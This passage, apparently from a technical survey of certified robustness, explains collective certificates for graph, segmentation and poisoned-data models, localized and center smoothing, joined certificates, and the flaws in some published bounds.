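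The gain also depends on the graph. Of the three citation graphs tested, Cora-ML had the highest certified shares under the naive count, but PubMed, the largest, had the highest under the collective certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the graphs' structure. The choice of neural network matters too. At 21 attribute deletions on Cora-ML, the collective certificate covered 76.9 per cent of nodes for the standard network, 88.3 per cent for one that combines neighbours more robustly, and only 74 per cent for a third, also designed for robustness.

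All these results use the linear relaxation, which took 0.29 seconds per certificate on Citeseer and about five and a half minutes on PubMed, a graph of 19,717 nodes. The exact program's running time rose from a third of a second to 94 hours as the budget for attribute deletions grew, so Schuchardt and colleagues couldn't use it beyond a budget of 12 changes. Up to that budget, the relaxation certified at most about 4 per cent less than the exact program. The difference seemed to grow slightly with the budget, so we don't know how much the relaxation loses at budgets in the hundreds. The reported guarantees still hold, but any loss makes them weaker than they could be.

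### Added edges and injected nodes

Receptive fields don't help if the attacker can add edges. Deleting edges can only shrink a receptive field, but adding one can bring in a node from anywhere in the graph. The mask has to include every node that could influence the label in any graph the attacker is allowed to make. With a two-layer network, a single new edge can connect any two nodes, so every mask covers the whole graph. All the changes then count against every certificate, and the collective certificate is no better than the naive count.

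*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by limiting how much information new nodes can pass on. The attacker adds nodes with arbitrary attributes and connects each to a few others, as with fake accounts in a social network. The smoothing noise deletes each edge with one probability and each node with another. An injected node can affect a label only if a path of at most two edges from it to the labelled node survives the noise.

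If no such path survives, the base classifier returns the same label as it would without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winner's vote share by at most the probability that at least one path survives, and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The label is safe if this probability is less than half the gap between their vote shares without the attack.

Suppose information crosses one edge with probability s, which is the probability that the noise deletes neither the edge nor the node sending the information. A path of two edges then survives with probability s². Treating all paths as independent can only overstate the probability of E, so with m₁ direct links and m₂ longer paths it is at most

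1 − (1 − s)^m₁ · (1 − s²)^m₂

After we take logarithms, the certificate's condition is again that a weighted sum stays below a threshold. Each direct link has weight −ln(1 − s), each longer path has weight −ln(1 − s²), and the threshold is −ln(1 − gap/2). But the attacker can also build paths through two injected nodes, choosing both edges. The number of these paths is a sum of products of the attacker's variables, so the program is no longer linear. Lai and colleagues replace each product with a new, constrained variable and allow fractional values. They also devise a version with far fewer new variables, which first adds up the links between each injected node and the others. Both versions enlarge the attacker's options without removing any, so their bounds remain valid.

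They tested both versions on sets of 100 correctly labelled nodes. The table shows the percentage of these nodes certified on Citeseer, where each injected node could have four edges and the noise deleted 90 per cent of the edges and 80 per cent of the nodes:

| Injected nodes | Nodes certified one by one | Standard relaxation | Smaller relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
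| 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

Information crosses an edge with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so by the formula 35 direct links void the certificate even if the vote was unanimous. Fifty injected nodes can supply 35 links to any one target, so no target's prediction can be certified on its own. But even 140 injected nodes have only 560 edges in total, enough for 35 links to each of 16 targets. By this rough calculation, about 84 of the 100 targets should survive, close to the 81.2 per cent in the table.

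The paper's abstract reports the improvement from 0 to 81.2 per cent for injected nodes that make up 5 per cent of the graph, but on Citeseer, 140 nodes are 6.6 per cent. On Cora-ML, 140 nodes are 5 per cent, and the certified share rose from 0 to 86.2 per cent with noise that deleted 90 per cent of both edges and nodes.

Such strong noise leaves the classifier with little of the graph. Lai and colleagues kept only noise levels at which the classifier was at least as accurate as a network that ignores the edges. It matters whether the classifier is much more accurate than that network, because injected nodes can't change the predictions of a network that ignores the edges, even without a certificate.

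With 20 injected nodes, the relaxation certifies fewer predictions than the one-by-one method, for the same reason as in the two-label example. Lai and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, which takes little extra computation because both use the same votes. On Cora-ML with the stronger noise, however, the one-by-one method certified every target against 100 injected nodes, while the smaller relaxation certified 90 per cent. The relaxation can't be the only cause of this gap. By the formula above, 69 direct links are enough to break a unanimous prediction at that noise level, so the one-by-one method must be using a tighter bound.

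### Poisoned training data

Altering the training data is a shared attack, because every later prediction depends on the same altered dataset. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies predictions made by bagging, which trains many sub-classifiers on different subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Bagging resembles smoothing, with subsets of the training data in place of noisy copies of the input.

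The analysis assumes that the attacker fully controls any sub-classifier whose training subset contains an altered example. An optimization program chooses which training examples to alter and counts how many test predictions could change. Its exact solution gives a tight bound when only the subsets and votes are known, but finding that solution is NP-hard.

Suppose five sub-classifiers vote between two labels on three test inputs, and the winning label gets three votes on each input. Those votes come from sub-classifiers 1, 2 and 3 for the first input, from 3, 4 and 5 for the second, and from 1, 2 and 4 for the third. An attacker who controls one sub-classifier can flip any one of these predictions, so the naive count, which certifies each input separately, is 0. But no sub-classifier voted for the winner on all three inputs, so at least one prediction survives.

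The gain is usually smaller than with graphs because majorities overlap. In the example, any two majorities share at least one sub-classifier, so the attacker can always flip two predictions at once. But the predictions for two nodes in a graph may depend on entirely separate parts of it.

Ordinary bagging draws its subsets at random, so one training example may appear in many of them. Chen and colleagues instead assign examples to subsets with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. In the simplest version, each example belongs to exactly one subset. Inserting or deleting an example affects one sub-classifier, and modifying an example affects at most two, because it may move to another subset. The program has far fewer possible attacks to consider, because they differ only in which sub-classifiers the attacker controls.

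The following table shows how many of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test predictions they certified with 50 sub-classifiers and hashed subsets. The budget is the number of sub-classifiers the attacker can affect, as a share of the total:

| Budget | Naive count | Whole test set at once | Test set in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8221 | 8393 | 8694 |
| 15% | 6067 | 6204 | 6686 |
| 25% | 4229 | 4290 | 4826 |

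With randomly drawn subsets, the collective certificate covered only 3621 predictions at a budget of 5 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The choice of subsets therefore mattered much more than the choice between naive and collective counting.

In the last column, Chen and colleagues split the test set into groups, solve a separate program for each and add up the predictions that could change. This lets the attacker use a different poisoned dataset for each group, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the number of predictions that survive. With groups of one, it is the naive count. Solving the whole problem at once can't, in theory, give a weaker guarantee, but the solver ran out of time and returned a loose bound, while the smaller problems were easier to solve.

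On smaller problems with only two labels, the solver could find the exact answer. For a dataset of electricity prices with 20 sub-classifiers, an attacker who controlled one of them could change up to 142 of 10,000 predictions by the naive count, but at most 85 by the exact one. The relative improvement tends to shrink as the attacker's budget grows. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations to choose from, and one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions together.

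*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same idea to larger models that adapt to a new task from a few examples, some of which an attacker may have poisoned. Its collective variant, LeFCert-C, looks for the single allocation of poisoned examples that causes the most errors across the test set. The sample-wise version allows a different allocation for each test input, as the naive count does.

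*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends collective certificates to text by treating the choice of each token, a word or part of a word, as a classification. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote on the next token. It then uses the winning token's lead in votes at each test point to compute the smallest fraction of points that stay correct when one poisoning budget is shared across all of them. But a count of stable tokens is harder to interpret than a count of stable pixels, because each generated token becomes part of the input for later ones, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the text.

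## What if every prediction depends on the whole input?

Receptive fields add nothing to a collective certificate when every label depends on the whole input. A deep segmentation network may use the whole image to label each pixel, and some graph networks pass information across the entire graph.

A model that uses the whole input for every prediction may still rely mostly on a small region for each label. Schuchardt and colleagues call this soft locality, as opposed to the strict locality of a model with limited receptive fields. Many segmentation networks mainly use the pixels around the one they are labelling. Graph classifiers often assume that linked nodes belong to the same class, so they rely mostly on a node's neighbours. Transformers can attend to any part of a text, but may learn to ignore most of it.

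The weights of a base certificate can express this, though a mask can't. Those weights depend on the noise, so localized smoothing gives each label its own anisotropic noise, weak where the input matters most to that label and strong elsewhere.

### Noise that grows with distance

For an image, the method divides the pixels into a grid of cells. To label the pixels in one cell, it makes noisy copies of the whole image, with little noise in that cell and more in the cells farther away. The network segments every copy, but only the labels inside the chosen cell count towards the vote. The method repeats this for every cell and joins the results into a complete segmentation.

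In the experiments of Schuchardt and colleagues, the noise strength in a cell k steps away is

σ_k = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) · k/W

where W is the number of columns in the grid and k is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. The table shows the result for a grid of 3 by 5 cells with σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0. The last column gives the ℓ₂ change needed to break the certificate of a pixel with a vote share of 0.99, if the attacker alters only one cell at that distance.

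| Distance k | Noise strength | Weight 1/σ² | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 9.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 2.3 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 1.93 |

Pixels in different cells have their largest weights in different places, so the attacker has to split the budget. For two pixels at opposite ends of the grid, both with a vote share of 0.99, breaking either certificate alone takes a budget of 0.35, but breaking both with one image takes 0.49. If the two cells are adjacent, 0.45 is enough, because noise is still fairly weak one cell away, so a change in either cell counts substantially against both certificates. Breaking one such certificate in each of the 15 cells at once takes 0.83.

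These gains are relative to the naive count for the same noise, and that count may be low. An attacker who can target each label separately always puts the whole budget in that label's own cell, where the noise is weakest, so the naive count depends on σ_min. Ordinary smoothing with a larger σ everywhere could certify more. Localized smoothing is better only if the weak noise nearby keeps the labels accurate, the strong noise elsewhere does little harm, and the collective program recovers enough robustness.

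Receptive fields are the limiting case. Inputs outside a region get a weight of zero if their Gaussian noise is infinitely strong or, for binary data, if their flip probability is one half. If the label doesn't depend on those inputs, randomising them doesn't change the vote for it, so the threshold stays the same and the weights become a multiple of the mask. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that localized smoothing can reproduce the earlier graph certificates based on sparsity-aware smoothing. But their proof uses variance-constrained base certificates for both methods. It doesn't cover the exact base certificates for sparse data, because no single set of weights can describe their staircase-shaped guaranteed sets.

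### Keeping the program small

Applied directly, the collective program would need a budget variable for every input number and an indicator variable for every label. A Cityscapes street scene at half its original size has 1024 by 512 pixels, each with three colour values and one label, so the program would need about 2.1 million variables.

The grid and the rounding of thresholds remove most of them. With 4 by 6 cells and 2048 rounded thresholds per cell, the Cityscapes program has 24 budget variables and 49,152 indicators, and its size no longer depends on image resolution. Schuchardt and colleagues also leave out the labels that the naive count already certifies, then add the number of those labels to the result. Each program took 2.8 seconds to solve, while running the network on 153,600 noisy copies of an image took 1204 seconds.

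### Results on images

Schuchardt and colleagues compare methods by two measures. One is mean intersection over union, a standard measure of segmentation quality. For each class, they divide the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class by the number that belong to it according to the model, the true labels, or both. They then average these ratios over all classes. If a class covers 100 pixels and the model assigns it 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the ratio is 80/120, or about 0.67.

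Robustness is measured by the average certified radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the attacker's budget. The earlier graph experiments used a weighted average of budgets instead. More noise can raise the average certified radius while making the segmentation worse, so a fair comparison has to consider both robustness and segmentation quality. One setting dominates another if it is better on both.

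Schuchardt and colleagues ran their main image experiment on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a collection with labelled objects, and reduced each photograph to 166 by 250 pixels. The base model was a U-Net, a common segmentation network. They trained a separate network for each noise setting and compared localized smoothing with isotropic noise of strengths from 0.01 to 0.5.

They first made the U-Net strictly local by cutting each image into four parts and segmenting each part with the others blacked out. Localized smoothing then matched the segmentation quality of isotropic smoothing and increased the average certified radius. The largest reported increase was 22.4 "percentage points", which probably means 0.224, since a radius is a distance. Some gain is certain in this setting. If all pixels had the same certified radius, sharing the budget between four equal parts would raise the average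 by 54 per cent with the exact program and 42 per cent with the relaxation.

The unmodified U-Net is a better test, because each label can depend on the whole image. The experiment used a grid of 3 by 5 cells and 10,240 noisy copies per pixel label for both methods. Localized smoothing dominated isotropic smoothing among models with a mean intersection over union above 35.3 per cent. For example, isotropic noise of 0.1 gave a score of 46.3 per cent and an average certified radius of 0.24. Localized noise with σ_min = 0.09 and σ_max = 0.2 scored 6.1 points higher, with a radius of 0.25. Some of that gain may reflect chance differences in training, since each setting had its own network.

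With σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, the naive count certified nothing beyond a budget of 0.45, less than isotropic noise of 0.2 could certify. Solving the joint program for the same votes raised the limit to 1.15, a factor of 2.6. Sampling sets the naive limit. With 10,240 copies and a correction for 41,500 pixels, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 2.97σ, which is 0.45 for the weakest noise. If all thresholds are equal, the program multiplies this limit by 2.4 on such a grid, close to the factor in the experiment.

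The stated confidence level of these image results is too high, because the vote-share bounds use Holm's levels, which don't guarantee that all the bounds hold jointly at that confidence. With α = 0.01 and 41,500 pixels, the probability that at least one bound is too high could in principle reach about 11 per cent. The isotropic results have the same flaw, so it should matter little for the comparison.

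### The cost of many distributions

Labels in different cells can't share noisy copies, so a grid of 15 cells takes 15 times as many runs of the network to give every label the same number of votes. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave isotropic smoothing the same total of 153,600 copies, it did better than localized smoothing over most of the range. Localized smoothing remained ahead only for models with a mean intersection over union between 52.4 and 57.8 per cent or above 60.8 per cent.

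The extra copies help so much because many pixels have nearly unanimous votes. At σ = 0.1, the cap on the certified radius with 10,240 copies is about 0.30, and the average radius was already 0.24. With 153,600 copies the cap rises to 0.37, which increases the certified radius of every pixel that was near the old one.

Localized smoothing did worse on Cityscapes. With 24 cells and a different network, DeepLabv3, it had the advantage only for models with a mean intersection over union below 21 per cent, even when it could use 24 times as many copies in total. With equal totals, the threshold fell to 11 per cent, and a model that inaccurate has little practical use. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. They trained these networks with isotropic noise to save computation, the distance rule may not match the regions the network relies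 on, and DeepLabv3 may be less local than the U-Net because it is designed to gather information from a wider area.

### Results on graphs

Localized smoothing did better on Citeseer. The classifier was APPNP, which predicts a label for each node and then averages these predictions over the whole graph, giving closely connected nodes more influence. Schuchardt and colleagues split the graph into five clusters. To classify the nodes in one cluster, they randomly deleted node attributes. The probability of deletion was low in that cluster and higher, up to 95 per cent, in clusters with fewer links to it.

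Each method used 500,000 noisy copies, which left localized smoothing with 100,000 per cluster. Even so, the most accurate localized model was about 7 points more accurate than any isotropic model. The average certified radius against deleted attributes was up to three times as large. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that noise on distant nodes may remove misleading details while preserving the attributes that matter most.

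Locality explains only part of the threefold increase, because some of it came from smoothing scores instead of votes. The localized models used variance-constrained certification, while the isotropic ones used the exact certificate for votes. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave both methods variance-constrained certificates, the difference in accuracy remained, but isotropic smoothing certified more deletions than it had with the exact vote-based certificate.

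On Cora-ML, localized smoothing could raise the average certified radius against deletions by 20 per cent over the best isotropic model, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Some isotropic models were more robust to added attributes than any localized one. The same happened on Citeseer with a six-layer graph convolutional network.

Weak base certificates are a likely cause. The noise added each missing attribute with a probability of only 1 per cent. With that setting and a deletion probability of 75 per cent, an adversarial addition has a weight of 1.92, compared with 0.27 for a deletion. An addition's weight becomes small only when the noise deletes nearly every attribute. In the six-layer experiment, the average certified radius of the variance-constrained base certificates was at most half the best isotropic result from the exact method. The collective program improved on them but remained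 below that result.

### Bounding the change of the whole output

A collective guarantee is also possible without base certificates. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) treats the whole output as one point in a space with a distance. For segmentations, the distance could be the number of pixels whose labels differ. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of x.

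Suppose the attacker can change the input x by at most ε in ℓ₂ norm, and a ball of radius R around the smoothed output at x contains slightly more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs there. By the usual Gaussian calculation, this ball also contains more than half of the noisy outputs at any allowed x'. The smallest ball containing half of the outputs at x' therefore has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap because together their shares of those outputs exceed one, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

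If ε = σ, for instance, the ball of radius R must contain just over 84 per cent of the noisy outputs. If those outputs differ from the smoothed output in at most 2 per cent of the pixel labels, no allowed attack can change more than 4 per cent of the labels. Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R, with R now measured around that output.

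The method doesn't certify any particular pixel, so Schuchardt and colleagues have to assume that the attacker changes correct labels first when they calculate certified accuracy. On the strictly local image model, both localized smoothing and isotropic voting dominated center smoothing.

Center smoothing can give weak guarantees for long lists of labels. Suppose, for example, that noise changes each pixel's label with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Almost every noisy segmentation then differs from the majority labels in about a tenth of the pixels. The bound allows a fifth of the labels to change, even when the attacker's budget is zero. In the practical version, which must choose one of the noisy segmentations as its centre, the bound allows more than half to change. Separate base certificates would cover every pixel up to a budget of 1.28σ.

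At larger budgets, center smoothing can give the stronger guarantee. If no noisy segmentation ever differed from the smoothed output in more than a tenth of the pixels, at least four fifths of the labels would survive an attack of any size, because the ball would always contain every output. Pixelwise certificates can't use this information, since it concerns how errors occur together. Center smoothing also works for outputs that aren't lists of labels, such as generated images, if there is a suitable distance between them.

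### When separate noise is worthwhile

The experiments favour localized smoothing when the model relies on identifiable regions, a few distributions are enough, and running the model takes little compute. Large segmentation networks may meet none of these conditions. A defender can always fall back on a one-cell grid, which is ordinary isotropic smoothing.

Better noise might make the method useful for more models. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, a 2025 paper on anisotropic noise, optimises the noise parameters for different input dimensions instead of fixing them by a rule. Optimising the noise for each group of labels could replace the assumption that importance falls with distance in the image, but each additional distribution would still need its own samples.

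Several later papers on segmentation have kept isotropic noise. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* changes the labels instead. If the votes for a pixel are split between "car" and "truck", the method can certify "vehicle". It uses an initial set of noisy copies to compare the average scores of the two leading classes, and chooses a coarser label when the scores are close. It then uses a fresh set of copies to collect the votes for the certificate.

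Coarser labels are easier to certify but less informative, so they score lower on the paper's measure, certified information gain. With 19 classes, a correct certified label that covers three of them scores 0.63 instead of 1. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, the method reduced abstentions at a radius of 0.34 from 45 to 32 per cent of pixels and raised the average gain from 0.31 to 0.35. If only "vehicle" is certified, an attack within the radius can still change "car" to "truck". The same grouping of votes should work with localized noise, where a larger vote share would raise the threshold η in the collective program.

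Deterministic base certificates would remove the need for sampling, so there would be no cap from a finite number of copies, no correction for thousands of pixels, and no need to divide the copies between distributions. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest developing such certificates for anisotropic noise, and the collective program could use them without modification.

Certificates that don't use smoothing are another option. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) bounds a graph network's outputs over a whole set of inputs and passes the results to a collective program. On Citeseer, certifying nodes one by one gave no guarantees beyond a budget of 150 changes, while the collective certificate still certified some nodes at 1000.

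For images, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, so that a single run certifies a radius. It reports that researchers have recently applied such networks to medical image segmentation. However, a single radius per pixel gives a set of balls, which do not help the collective program. The program would need a separate limit for each part of the image. Against an ℓ₁ attacker, for example, the weight w_d could be the fastest rate at which changing coordinate d can reduce the winning label's lead, and η could be the lead itself.

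## Can certificates at several points be joined?

We can also certify the same prediction at several inputs and take the union of the guaranteed sets. Suppose f returns the label y at both x and x₂, with guaranteed sets H and H₂. Then f(x') = y for every x' in H or H₂, so H ∪ H₂ is a guaranteed set for the prediction at x.

If the two sets overlap, we don't have to check that the labels match, because f returns a single label at a shared point, and that label must equal both f(x) and f(x₂). This requires both certificates to be for the same f, with the same base classifier and the same noise.

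Against an attacker who can move in any direction, the union is an improvement only if it contains a larger ball around x. The simplest way to get one would be to find a nearby point x₂ whose certified ball contains it. If x₂ is at distance s from x and has certified radius R₂, its ball contains a ball of radius R₂ − s around x, which exceeds the original radius R only if R₂ > R + s.

### Why a single larger ball never appears

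With Gaussian noise and exact vote shares, R₂ can't be that large. The half-space calculation shows that moving a distance s lowers Φ⁻¹ of y's share by at most s/σ. Applied to the step from x₂ back to x, it gives

σΦ⁻¹(q at x) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(q at x₂) − s

which says that R ≥ R₂ − s. The certified radius therefore changes by at most the distance moved, a property called 1-Lipschitz continuity. The radius that uses the runner-up's share has the same property. If g is a half-space and x₂ lies directly away from its boundary, R₂ is exactly R + s, and the smaller ball touches the larger one from the inside.

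The argument rules out a single larger ball, but several balls can together cover a larger one. In the cat-and-dog case with σ = 0.5, the certified radius at x is 1.2. At the points one unit to either side of x, fewer votes go to "dog" and the radius is 1.53. Those two balls together cover every input within 2.53 of x, more than double the radius certified at x.

This works well because the input is a single number. If the input has two coordinates and "dog" occupies a thin vertical strip, the same two balls reach only 1.16 directly above x, less than the original ball does. To enlarge the ball around x, the defender has to cover its whole surface.

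This can take an enormous number of balls. Covering a ball of radius 1.1R with balls of radius R requires at least 1.1ᵈ balls, since their volumes must add up to at least the volume they cover. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3072, that is more than 10¹²⁷. Even if each added ball had radius 1.05R, the lower bound would be about 10⁶².

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, reach a similar conclusion by comparison with the kissing number, which is the number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24. Covering balls have to overlap, so the comparison only suggests the rate of growth. They stop at two added balls, with centres on opposite sides of x. If the centres lie at distances s₂ and s₃ and the radii are R₂ and R₃, the spheres meet at a distance r from x, where

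r² = [ s₃(R₂² − s₂²) + s₂(R₃² − s₃²) ] / (s₂ + s₃)

When g is a half-space and the centres lie on a line perpendicular to its boundary, this gives r = R, so there is no gain. With other classifiers, joining certificates can increase the radius even when the vote shares are exact. Suppose g returns "dog" only in a slab that begins 3σ from x and ends at 3.5σ. Two balls centred 2σ to either side of x, on the line through x perpendicular to the slab, raise the certified radius from 3.06σ to 3.07σ.

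### What the search found

Cullen and colleagues use gradient search to look for a better centre. At each step they compute a new certificate at the current x₂ from 1000 or 1500 noisy copies, and they keep the largest radius that any of these certificates implies for x. They tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best of their methods improved the radius for more than 80 per cent of images, by about 5 per cent on average. With networks trained to have large certified radii, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 4 percentage points. With the more accurate of two ways to compute the gradient, the time per Tiny-ImageNet image rose from 0.12 seconds to 2.87 seconds with one added ball and 7.95 seconds with two.

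The Lipschitz argument shows that one added ball can't improve the certificate when vote shares are exact, so any improvement must come from sampling error. Sampling error is also large enough to produce one. With σ = 0.5, q = 0.9 and 1000 copies, the certified radius is about 0.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.027 across samples. Certifying x itself ten times and keeping the best result would give a radius about 7 per cent larger on average. Cullen and colleagues don't state a confidence level or correct it for the number of attempts.

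They also observe that, at a given radius, the improvement is larger with stronger noise, and suggest that the search can gain more when the second class has a larger share. Sampling error would produce the same pattern. At a radius of 0.5 with 1000 copies, its standard deviation is about 0.024 for σ = 0.5 and 0.041 for σ = 1.

Some of these larger radii may still be correct. The bound on q is deliberately low, so the radius of 0.56 is smaller than the exact radius of 0.64, and a luckier sample at x₂ can recover part of the difference. But the same copies are more useful at x, where ten thousand of them give a radius of 0.61 at the usual error probability, with no search.

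Information about the neighbourhood can help more when it is included in the worst-case calculation, as Mohapatra and colleagues do with the measured gradient. Joining balls is cruder because it derives each ball from one vote share alone, without checking whether a single g could be the worst case for all of them.

### How the error probabilities add up

A joined certificate can be false only if at least one of its parts is false, so its error probability is at most the sum of its parts' error probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove this for two certificates with different error probabilities.

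Bonferroni's correction therefore works here too, with M as the number of parts, and it reduces the radius only slightly when each part has enough copies. For 100 balls, each with 10,000 copies and 90 per cent agreement, it lowers the radius of each ball from 0.61 to about 0.60.

M has to include every certificate the defender chose from, even the discarded ones. The defender can instead choose the centres with one set of copies and certify them with fresh ones, as Cohen and colleagues do when they guess the winning label. M then includes only the balls in the final union.

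### When only some inputs are valid

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker's x' must lie in a cube. Any part of the ball around x that is outside the cube doesn't need to be covered, and adding a single ball can then increase the certified radius around x. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1, with x = 0.1 and R = 0.3. A second centre at 0.3 with radius 0.45 covers everything from 0 to 0.75, which raises the radius around x to 0.65. This example is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, which allows a radius of up to 0.5 at the second centre.

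Cullen and colleagues use this in a "boundary treatment" of their single-ball method, but their printed formula can certify too large a radius. It checks whether the added ball reaches a face of the cube, when it should check whether the ball's nearest surface point to x lies beyond that face. For x = (0.4, 0.4), x₂ = (0.3, 0.4) and a linear g that changes its label where the first coordinate is 0.65, the exact radii are 0.25 at x and 0.35 at x₂. The added ball extends past the cube's left face, so the formula returns 0.44, although the label changes at a distance of 0.25 to the right of x. The gains reported for this variant may therefore include some radii that are too large.

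The defender might also want to restrict the noisy copies, for instance by discarding those that aren't valid images. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can invalidate the usual formula. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and y gets 90 per cent of the votes that remain. The proof of the radius concerns the probability of one fixed event, here "the filter keeps the copy and g returns y", which is only 0.09. The 90 per cent vote share is that probability divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which changes as the input moves.

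A small counterexample has a single number as input and σ = 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1, and g returns one label for those on the left and another for those on the right. At x = −0.1, the left label gets 57.6 per cent of the retained votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the predicted label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away and within that radius.

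The usual formula remains valid if the set of retained copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid images is convex. Discarding every noisy copy that has an out-of-range value would be impractical, since even for a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, only about one copy in 10⁶² would have every value in range. Because the cube limits each value separately, one can instead redraw each out-of-range value on its own and get the same distribution. Clipping values to the range is simpler and always safe, because it acts on each copy in the same way regardless of the input and so counts as part of g.

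For other filters, Khilji and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and count discarded copies in the denominator. In the example where the filter discards nine in ten copies, y then has a share of 0.09 and its rivals at most 0.01, which gives a radius of 0.49σ. Using y's 90 per cent share of the retained votes in the formula would give 1.28σ. Every method needs some information beyond this share, because for any value below 1, some filters put the nearest label change arbitrarily close to x.

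One test used a published CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only the noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the uncorrected calculation gives a certified accuracy of 60.1 per cent, and the corrected one gives 32.0 per cent. Attacks on 128 selected images found altered versions of 12 of them that were inside the claimed radius but received a different label. Smoothing without the filter certified 39.2 per cent, so the filter reduced provable robustness.

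The certified radius can be larger when there is a known limit on how widely the retained copies spread. With a filter designed to have such a limit, the corrected count certified 725 of 2000 images at a radius of 0.2, and a divergence bound that uses the limit certified 892. Plain smoothing again did better, certifying 948.

### Discarding directions instead of copies

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, restrict the input before adding noise. They assume that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional part of the cube. Their classifier first projects an image onto the directions in which the training images vary most, adds the noise there, and reconstructs an image for the network to label. A change in a discarded direction never reaches the network. The guaranteed set is

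H = { x' : ‖Uᵀ(x' − x)‖₂ ≤ R }

where the columns of U are the retained directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. This is a cylinder with radius R in those directions and no limit in the others, except where it leaves the cube.

With 450 of the 3072 directions on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 85.8 per cent. The median volume of H inside the cube rose from 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵. In 3072 dimensions, a ball gains the same 1202 orders of magnitude in volume when its radius grows by a factor of 2.5. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 150 directions were enough to keep accuracy at 91.4 per cent, compared with 92.6, and the volume rose by about 2700 orders of magnitude.

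The ordinary certified radius is still R, because an attacker can make the whole allowed change in a retained direction. But the extra volume does cover real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions that carry almost none of the variation in the data. When allowed roughly four times as much change per pixel value, this attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one.

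### Known invariances

Moving an input along the discarded directions never changes the label the projected classifier gives it, so the classifier is invariant to such movement. Other models are invariant by design. For example, a model that classifies objects from a laser scan receives a list of points in space, and it can be built so that rotating or shifting the whole object never changes the label.

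For a classifier like this, every certificate extends to all transformed copies of its members. If x' is in H and T is a rotation that never changes the label, then f(Tx') = f(x') = y. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* calls the result an orbit-based certificate. It requires f to be invariant, which the developer can arrange through g when the Gaussian noise has equal strength in every coordinate. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the input, or reordering its points, then gives the same distribution of noisy inputs whether it is done before or after adding the noise, so f inherits these invariances from g. If the noise differs between coordinates, f may not inherit them.

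For shifts, one subtracts the points' average movement before measuring the distance. Moving each of 100 points by 0.1 in the same direction is an ℓ₂ change of 1.0, but the distance after subtraction is zero. If the attacker also moves one point by a further 0.3, the distance is only about 0.3. For rotations, one turns the altered object to fit the original as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance.

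The paper tests both certificates on two-dimensional point clouds made from MNIST digits, with σ = 0.1, by adding a random change of length 0.1 and rotating the result. The ordinary certificate covers almost nothing at 2 degrees, while the coverage of the orbit-based one barely changes up to 10 degrees. The ordinary certificate fails because a 2-degree rotation moves the average cloud, which has an ℓ₂ norm of 10.67, by 0.37, and with 10,000 noisy copies no certified radius at this noise level can exceed about 0.32.

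Knowing the invariance could in principle certify more than this, because it also limits which base classifiers the worst case may use. It adds nothing for shifts, because once we remove the average movement, the worst-case half-space is itself invariant to shifts and remains a possible g. But a half-space with a vote share strictly between 0 and 1 is never invariant to rotations, since rotating the object can carry it across the boundary. The worst rotation-invariant classifier therefore lowers the vote share strictly less than the half-space does, unless the altered object is a rotation of the original. This classifier assigns labels by comparing the two noise densities after averaging each over all rotations.

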